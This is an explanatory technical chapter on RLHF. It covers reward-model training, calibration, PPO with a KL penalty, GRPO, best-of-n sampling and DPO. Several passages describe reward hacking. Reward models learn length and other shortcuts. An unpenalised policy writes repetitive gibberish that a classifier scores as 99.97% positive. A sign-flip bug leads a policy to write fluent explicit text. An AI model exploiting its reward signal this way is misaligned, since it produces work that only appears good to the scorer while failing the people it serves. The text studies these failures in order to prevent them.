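Companies with popular chatbots can also collect comparisons from their users. Lambert gives an example in which ChatGPT showed two responses for the user to compare. Users can't tell whether a company uses their choices to train its next model or only to compare versions.

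Developers' spending on experts does not show how many human comparisons they use, because human data has other uses. According to Lambert, the other main ones are now writing prompts for post-training and creating tasks at the limit of what models can do.

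## Training the reward model

A reward model learns from comparisons in much the same way whether people or models supply them. Training turns tens of thousands of choices between two responses into a rule for scoring a single response.

### From scores to probabilities

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score and assumes that the scores determine how often one item beats another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it as follows, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

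P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives a more useful form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The model's predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Chess ratings use the same formula on another scale, where one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

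Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three lists of career ideas, A, B and C. The gap between A and B is 1, so a person should prefer A to B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. The gap between A and C is 2, so the probability of preferring A to C is 0.88.

Training compares these predictions with the labels. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

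loss = −ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

| Label | Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability the model gave this label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A beats B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B beats A | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| C beats A | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

After each batch of labels, training adjusts the model to raise the score of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. Each label is weighted by the probability that the model gave to the opposite result. If the model gave A a 0.73 probability of beating B, a label preferring A has a weight of 0.27 and a label preferring B has a weight of 0.73, so labels the model rated less likely change it more.

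When labellers disagree, the reward model learns scores that reflect a compromise. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the average loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.58 when A scores 1 point higher, and 0.67 when A scores 2 points higher. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing A. The model would learn the same gap whether every labeller wavered between A and B or two groups had firm and opposite preferences. Single scores also can't represent circular preferences, where people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

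### Replacing the output layer

At each token, a language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers. Its final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. They read that number at the last token, when the model has processed the prompt and the whole response.

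The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned about language. Stiennon and colleagues found that both these starting weights and the order of the data affected the result, so they trained between three and ten versions of a reward model and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for all their policies, including the one with 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

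The loss depends only on differences between scores, so if the model gave A, B and C scores of 102, 101 and 100, every probability in the example would stay the same. Training therefore leaves the overall level of the scores arbitrary, and developers usually set it afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then means, roughly, that a response is better than what a person typically wrote.

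This shift does not make scores for different prompts comparable. Labellers never compared career advice with a poem, so adding three points to the score of every response to one of the two prompts would not change the loss. Scaling the scores does matter, because doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the predicted chance that A beats B from 0.73 to 0.88.

### Learning from a ranking

A labeller who ranks the three lists A, B, C supplies three comparisons: A over B, A over C and B over C. With the scores above, their losses are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the losses over all the pairs in a ranking, which here gives 0.25. Averaging gives each prompt the same weight, whether the labeller ranked four responses or nine.

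They had first tried shuffling the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, but this caused overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not help with new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. After shuffling, those pairs fall in different batches, so the model can train on the same response eight times in a single pass through the data.

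Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch avoids this, because the model scores each response once and makes one adjustment based on all 36 pairs. It also saves a lot of computation, since nine scores are enough to calculate every difference. Ouyang and colleagues put 64 prompts in each batch and left out ties, so a batch held up to 2,304 comparisons. Keeping the pairs together greatly improved the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

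### Why training usually lasts one pass

The three early studies that report how long they trained their reward models all used a single epoch, or pass through the data. The InstructGPT researchers trained their supervised model on demonstrations for 16 epochs, but their reward model quickly overfitted when they trained it on the comparisons more than once. The number of epochs mattered far more than the learning rate, which they could change by up to half with little effect.

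The loss function helps explain this. The loss on a single label never reaches zero, so the model can always reduce it by widening the gap. On the first pass, the easiest way to do so is to learn what good responses have in common. On later passes, a model with billions of parameters can also memorise individual labels, including mistaken ones, and assign them ever higher probabilities.

Training for one epoch is a rule of thumb that developers can test. Malik and colleagues trained reward models with many combinations of starting model and data, and listed the best version of each. Eight of the 18 listed models had trained for two epochs. Several of these eight also worked well when the researchers used them to tune a language model.

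### More labels or a larger model

Stiennon and colleagues measured how accuracy on held-out comparisons changed with data and model size. They trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8.

At 1.1 points per doubling of the data, gaining five more points from data alone would take about 4.5 doublings. That is about 23 times as many labels, which would increase the study's 64,832 comparisons to around 1.5 million. Gaining the same five points from size alone would take a model about seven times larger.

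Both calculations assume that the trend continues, and the experiment covered only three doublings of the data. Label noise also limits how accurate a reward model can appear, and OpenAI's was already close to that limit. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller 71% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time, and a labeller agreed with the majority of a group of others 74% of the time.

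Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in dialogue. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the data or the model size by a given factor. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The trend was less regular when they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data.

More labels from the same people may also teach the model those people's habits. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Most of what the reward model learned therefore applied to other labellers from the same hiring process.

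### Whether the probabilities are right

A reward model can pick the right response in a pair but assign that choice too high or too low a probability. When a well-calibrated model gives its choices a probability of 73%, about 73% of them are right. Calibration matters because the reinforcement-learning stage uses the size of the score, not just which response scores higher.

Bai and colleagues checked calibration by grouping held-out pairs by the gap between their scores and measuring accuracy in each group. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the Bradley-Terry curve very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, so workers agreed with its choices a little more often than it predicted.

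A reward model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on some comparisons. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Two excellent responses are harder to tell apart and usually have similar scores, and the training data contained few such pairs. These comparisons matter most once the policy has improved.

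A reward model can also be confidently wrong about text unlike its training data. On a set of test comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, the largest model chose the better response 86% of the time, above the average human score of 75% that another group had reported. But it made a few errors with great confidence. In the worst one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits it doesn't know. The other response is a polished explanation with false details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. Its training comparisons contained only text written by models, so they probably included few errors this carefully disguised.

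### Length and other shortcuts

To find out what their reward model had learned, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labellers then compared the original with the edited version, and the reward model scored both. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the model. The reward model usually scored the improved summary higher, but did so less often when the improvement removed words.

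Labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, which could cover more of the post within the study's length limit. A reward model easily learns to use length, because length predicts the labellers' choice more often than not. The model then scores longer summaries higher even where people would have noticed that the extra words added nothing.

When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model preferred the correct version 97% of the time, which it could not have done by relying only on length. But other tests revealed more of these shortcuts. When offered a post's title once or the same title twice, the larger model chose the repeated title 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model. The smaller model, however, preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end about two times in three, even for posts from a forum where people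 share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. About two thirds of the training posts concerned relationships, and many of those end by asking for advice.

Developers can find the shortcuts a reward model has learned with little effort by making small changes to a response that should lower its score or leave it unchanged, then checking whether the score rises. A single accuracy figure doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because in most ordinary pairs they favor the same response that real quality does.

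### Learning from forum votes

Most teams cannot afford 1.5 million labels, but public forums contain far more judgements than that. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba and Fudan University. They treated the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. They then trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once.

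The team had first compared forums by training the same model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. A model trained only on pairs from the mathematics site scored 83.3, which means much of what it learned from votes on mathematics also applied to general conversation.

The benefit of more votes depended on what the researchers tested:

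| Type of test | Example | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting flaws | A well-written answer that is off topic or contains a planted error | Loss fell steadily for models of every size |
| Questions with a right answer | Mathematics, code and factual knowledge | The largest model improved on every test, the smallest on none |
| Taste | Visitors' choices between chatbots | No steady improvement at any size |

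Style may be one reason for the last result. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models that labelled the test data still favoured long answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the tests of taste. But more training data still did not help, and the team could not fully explain why.

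The same project shows how a length shortcut develops. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about level on the first group and slowly rose on the second. The model had learned the common case almost at once and spent most of its training learning the exceptions. This suggests that a reward model trained on a small dataset may finish training while it still depends heavily on length.

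Forum votes can replace human labels, but a reward model can also be trained on votes first and then on labels. Anthropic had already trained its 2022 reward models this way. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on forum votes, on existing preference datasets and tested whether it could spot attractive but flawed responses. With about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, starting from the forum model raised accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6%. With about 800,000 comparisons from another collection, it raised accuracy only from 83.4% to 85.7%. Forum votes are therefore most useful to teams that can afford few labels of their own.

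### Reward models that write before they score

A reward model with a single output computes its score in one forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. A language model can instead write an assessment before giving a score or choosing the best response. For a mathematics problem, it might solve the problem itself and check each response against its solution. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of learning from rewards, calls language models used in this way generative reward models. Some benchmarks test the quality of their written criticisms as well as their final judgments.

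Developers can train a model judge on comparisons by rewarding it when its verdict matches the label, or they can prompt an existing model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives model judges written guidance, which it calls a skill. The researchers used 500 test cases to develop the guidance and the other 1,263 to evaluate it.

The main drawback is the extra computation. A tuning run may need scores for two million responses, as in the 2019 study. If each assessment took 500 tokens, the reward model would write a billion tokens, while an ordinary reward model would write none. The verdicts can also be less informative, since "A is better" does not show by how much.

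Writing first also doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. Training a model to write the labeller's reason lowered its score in the HelpSteer2 experiment described earlier. Malik and colleagues published mixed results in 2025. In most of the 1,865 cases in their benchmark, RewardBench 2, the model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25.

| Reward model | Average | Mathematics | Staying on topic | Precise instructions |
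|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (single score) | 84.1 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted language model) | 79.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted language model) | 76.5 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 41.9 |

The small specialised model had the highest average, while Gemini was far ahead on mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer. That advantage may come partly from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics rather than from writing out its reasoning. Among the single-score models Malik and colleagues trained, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known for mathematics, beat much larger ones built on Llama. All the models in the table are now old, so the scores are better evidence of the trade-off than of which kind of reward model is best in late 2026.

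### Benchmark scores and the tuned model

Developers want to choose a reward model without tuning a language model with each candidate. The first widely used benchmark for this purpose, *RewardBench* (2024), uses pairs of responses in chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after tuning.

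RewardBench 2 was partly a response to this problem. About 70% of its prompts are real, previously unpublished requests to chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. One set tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Another asks questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model does not strongly favour one of them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that was right on 90% of pairs would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³ = 0.73).

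Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predicted their performance in best-of-n sampling, which means drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. One language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses the reward models picked, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Most of the tasks involved mathematics, code, facts or explicit instructions, so this is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

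The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to tune a language model with PPO. Before tuning, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which averaged around 60 on the tasks.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did badly in PPO. These had started from a different model than the policy, though both were Llama models. Results also suffered when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts than PPO used. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among responses the language model already writes, but PPO changes what the model writes, so errors in the reward model can build up (a later section explains how).

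Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gave A, B and C scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would rank them as before, but the policy would have almost no incentive to produce A instead of C. Malik and colleagues cite research by Razin and colleagues showing that this spread affects how well reinforcement learning works. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own language model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

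## Optimising the model against the reward model

With a reward model that can score any response, developers can train the policy to earn higher scores. They also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model, because the highest-scoring text is often text nobody would want to read.

### The objective and its penalty

Most later work follows the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. For a response y to a prompt x, the policy earns

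R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes the response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model writes it. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the logarithm is about 2.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so training maximises

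expected reward − β × KL divergence

The coefficient β is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for summaries of news articles.

The penalty keeps the text natural. In the 2019 style tasks, labellers judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues found that the penalty also helped stop the policy from settling on a single kind of response. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most reliable.

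Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to continue passages from books, taking the reward from a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to recognise positive text. The policy continued three different passages with the same words: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" On average, the classifier gave this policy's output a 99.97% probability of being positive. In another run, the researchers replaced the penalty with a bonus for unpredictable output, but the policy still wrote gibberish.

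### The best policy for a given penalty

Suppose the policy can write only the three lists of career ideas from the previous section, A, B and C, which scored 2, 1 and 0. The reference model writes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it writes the worst list most often.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one list to another can't improve the objective. The score minus the penalty must therefore be the same for all three lists. (Moving probability also changes the penalties, but this effect is equal for every list and cancels out.) If c is the shared value, then

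r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = c

Solving for the policy's probability gives

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results. With β at 1, the multipliers for A, B and C are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The products are 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50, which add up to 2.79, and dividing by that total gives 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18.

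| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ideal policy, β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Always writing A earns the highest score but moves the policy 1.61 nats from the reference model. With β at 1, its score after the penalty is 0.39, lower than the 0.70 that the reference model earns without tuning. The ideal policy scores 1.03 after the penalty.

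The formula also shows that tuning changes how often the model writes responses it could already write. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

Halving β has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling every score. A value of β that works with one reward model may therefore be far too low or too high for another. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1 each time they retrained it, so that the same β would have a similar effect.

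Developers can't calculate the ideal policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 continuations of 24 tokens. In their experiment with the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, their own policy still earned clearly less than the ideal one at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

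### The bug that reversed the reward

A coding error made a 2019 model write only sexually explicit text in a run meant to produce cheerful continuations of book passages. Ziegler and colleagues had flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising their code. Such a mistake usually produces incoherent text, presumably because it also turns the KL penalty into a reward for diverging from the reference model. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well, restoring its normal direction. The policy therefore learned to write the lowest-scoring text that still read like natural English.

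In the career example with β at 1, reversing the scores but keeping the penalty would give C a probability of 0.78 and A only 0.04.

In the real run, the penalty made the failure worse because it kept the offensive text fluent, and fluent offensive text can do more harm than gibberish. A program that monitored only the KL divergence would have missed the problem, since the policy was still close to the reference model. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed it. If labellers had been able to stop training, as the researchers later proposed, one of them could have ended the run while the researchers slept.

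### Proximal policy optimisation, step by step

All four early language studies used PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for simulated robots and video games. For a language model, it repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used 512 responses per batch for summaries.
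2. The reward model scores each complete response. A program also compares the policy's and reference model's probabilities for each token and subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value model estimates how much reward the policy would normally earn from that point in the response. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is called the advantage.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

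PPO needs the value model because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a score means little by itself. At the start of training in the career example, the policy's expected reward is 0.7. Subtracting this from each list's score gives an advantage of 1.3 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.7 for C. Adding 100 to every score would also raise the expected reward by 100, leaving these advantages unchanged.

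The limit in the last step is called clipping. Generating responses is slow, so PPO trains on each batch several times, and Ziegler and colleagues made four passes. But the advantages describe the policy that wrote the batch, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote it. Training maximises the smaller of two quantities:

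ratio × advantage, and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

The ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2 for ε. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. With that ε, the objective stops improving once the probability rises to 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if it is negative. Because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped quantities, clipping doesn't apply when a probability has moved in the wrong direction, so training can still correct it.

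Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch, but many small updates could still move it far from the reference model. The KL penalty limits the total change since tuning began.

Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74. Training without a limit averaged −0.39, because it did far worse than a random policy on one task. The policies were tiny networks, so the exact ranking may not hold for language models, but unlimited updates are probably dangerous there too.

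A PPO run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Only the policy and the value model change during training. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size, so a run with their 6.7-billion-parameter policy involved about 27 billion parameters. They started the value model as a copy of the reward model. They kept it separate from the policy because its early updates could otherwise damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter value model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

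### Controlling the distance and protecting old skills

Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they instead chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

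If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the error is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Because β never changes by more than 2% at a time, doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments, and one unusual batch can't destabilise the run.

They aimed for a KL divergence from the reference model of 10 nats on cheerful text and 6 on descriptive text. At 10 nats, the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce a continuation that the policy writes. Over 24 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

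The KL penalty measures change only on the prompts used for tuning, and the model may lose skills that these prompts don't exercise. Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept training the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text while PPO tuned it on customers' prompts:

expected reward − β × KL divergence + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets how much the pretraining text counts. This method is called PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models tuned with it. Labellers liked their responses about as much as those of the models tuned without pretraining text.

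Ouyang and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler remedy, a larger β, but the reward fell considerably and performance on two reading comprehension tests never fully recovered. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A large β restrains the policy on customers' prompts, where the developers want it to change. Pretraining text protects the other skills more directly.

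Other research does support keeping the KL divergence small. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much a model forgot. InstructGPT's results suggest that relying on the KL penalty alone to prevent forgetting can still substantially reduce the reward.

Researchers now use the term "replay" for the general technique of mixing old data into new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text worked in place of real pretraining text. This could help teams that tune a downloaded model but lack its pretraining data, though the experiments used next-token prediction, not reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that replay also reduced lasting losses during reinforcement learning on mathematics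 and code.

### Replacing the value model with a group

The value model is often as large as the policy, and its task is difficult because it must estimate at every token a score that the reward model usually gives only at the end of a response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

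For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. The advantage of each response is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains lists A, B and C once each, the average score is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, but usually subtracts the KL penalty separately instead of including it in the reward.

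Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. This suits reward models well, because they also learn from comparisons between responses to one prompt. GRPO doesn't need the large value model that PPO keeps in memory, but it requires generating more responses. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question. GRPO raised its model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This shows that GRPO works, but not whether it works better than PPO.

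GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a list contains four sensible suggestions and a bad one, training makes all five more likely or all five less likely. The policy has to learn from other responses which suggestion was bad. The original formula averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a long bad response gets a weaker correction than one in a short bad response. *OR Else* (2026) describes later work that identified and corrected a bias towards longer responses.

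Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in the reward model. If the three lists scored 0.02, 0.01 and 0, their advantages would still be 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so differences that may be only noise would change the policy as much as large, reliable ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that this equal treatment makes training unstable and leads to policies that exploit errors in the reward model. If all the responses get the same score, the group provides no information about which one to prefer.

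*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to mathematics, but DeepSeek soon used it on its general-purpose model too. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this brought the model closer to human preferences and improved its benchmark scores. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still used GRPO, with scores from several reward models, but subtracted the group's average score without dividing by the standard deviation.

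The DeepSeek-V3.2 team also had to deal with responses that no longer matched the policy being trained. The policy may have changed since it generated them, and the fast software used to generate text can calculate slightly different probabilities from the training software. The team left out responses with negative advantages when the policy had moved too far from the version that generated them, which made some otherwise unstable runs more stable.

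*Group Policy Gradient* (2025) says PPO dominated RLHF "until recently", and the 2026 paper on uncertain rewards treats GRPO as the usual way to tune the policy. Researchers still use PPO, though. Malik and colleagues used it to test reward models in 2025, and *OR Else* tried a replacement for the clipped update in both PPO and GRPO. Most of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods, so we can infer little from it about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use.

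### Whether to keep the penalty

Some teams have also removed the KL penalty when training models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, so there is no reward model whose errors the policy can exploit. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, whereas RLHF aims to change behaviour without moving far.

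Other experiments found drawbacks to removing the KL penalty. In *APO* (2025), which trained models on both images and text, the version without the penalty learned faster and reasoned better for most of the run, but its reasoning then began to deteriorate while the version with the penalty kept improving. The version without the penalty also did worse on general benchmarks throughout. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for removing the penalty often concerns base models without supervised fine-tuning. It kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the policy, which allowed the policy to keep improving after the penalty had begun to hold it back.

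When a program checks the answers, the reward stays reliable however far the policy moves, so developers don't need the KL penalty for that purpose. They may still want it to preserve natural text, variety and the model's older skills. With a learned reward model, they also need it to keep the policy from moving to where the scores are unreliable. A general-purpose model may therefore need different penalty strengths for different tasks, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 team found that the best strength varied by domain.

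### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. With best-of-n sampling, which Malik and colleagues used to test reward models, the user sees only the highest-scoring of n responses.

Suppose the reference model writes four career lists. The probability that none of them is A is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so the user sees A 59% of the time. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.53, at a KL divergence of 0.56 nats. The best possible policy at that divergence would score 1.55, only 0.02 higher.

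Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. The formula above comes from giving each response a rank between 0 and 1, so that a random response is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of n random ranks, u, then has a probability density of n × u^(n−1), and the formula is the KL divergence of this density from the uniform density.

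*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper limit, not an exact value. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n sampling can move at most 0.69 nats from the original model, by choosing the better output every time, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. For the four career lists, the formula gives 0.64 nats instead of the true 0.56. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice, as with long answers to open questions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the limit to a broader class of models.

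The distance grows slowly as n increases. By the formula, a thousand samples take the model 5.9 nats from its starting point, and matching the 10 nats of the cheerful policy from 2019 would take about 60,000 samples for every prompt. Best-of-n sampling is therefore practical for modest changes, while reinforcement learning can go much further. The share of cases in which the reward model scores the chosen response above a fresh sample also soon approaches its ceiling. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of 16 scores higher at most 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time.

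Best-of-n sampling still requires the model to generate n responses to every request. To avoid this, developers can generate the samples in advance and fine-tune the model to imitate the best ones, so that it later needs to generate only one response. Meta did this with Llama 2, and several later methods also train a model to reproduce the results of best-of-n sampling.

This approach needs no value model or clipped update, but it learns less from bad responses. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO with a version of this approach on tasks that a program can check. Both methods use four samples per prompt and the same kind of KL penalty. GRPO makes the failed responses less likely, while the simpler method discards them and trains the model to imitate the successful ones.

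## Tuning on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the same objective that PPO maximises. DPO needs less compute than PPO and is simpler to run, but in its basic form it learns only from responses already in the dataset, which causes several of its weaknesses.

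### From the ideal policy to a loss

The formula for the ideal policy starts from a known reward and gives the best policy for it. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z

The first term is easy to calculate, because the policy π and the reference model ρ can each compute the probability of a given response. The second is impractical, since Z is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels:

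r(A) − r(B) = β ln [π(A)/ρ(A)] − β ln [π(B)/ρ(B)]

This holds for the three lists of career ideas. With β at 1, the ideal policy wrote A, B and C with probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, while the reference model wrote them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The logarithms of the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's are 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03. The value for A is 2.0 higher than the value for C, which equals the gap between their rewards. Adding ln Z, which is 1.03, to each value gives back the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

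The policy can therefore take the reward model's place in the loss. If w is the response the labeller preferred, l is the one they rejected and σ is the logistic function, then

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(w)/ρ(w)] − β ln [π(l)/ρ(l)])

Training usually starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and every comparison has a predicted probability of 0.5. Each update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. As in reward-model training, the push is stronger when the label's predicted probability is lower. Here that probability comes from the policy's implied rewards. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

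DPO needs two models, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. It also skips the slow part of PPO, which is generating text during training.

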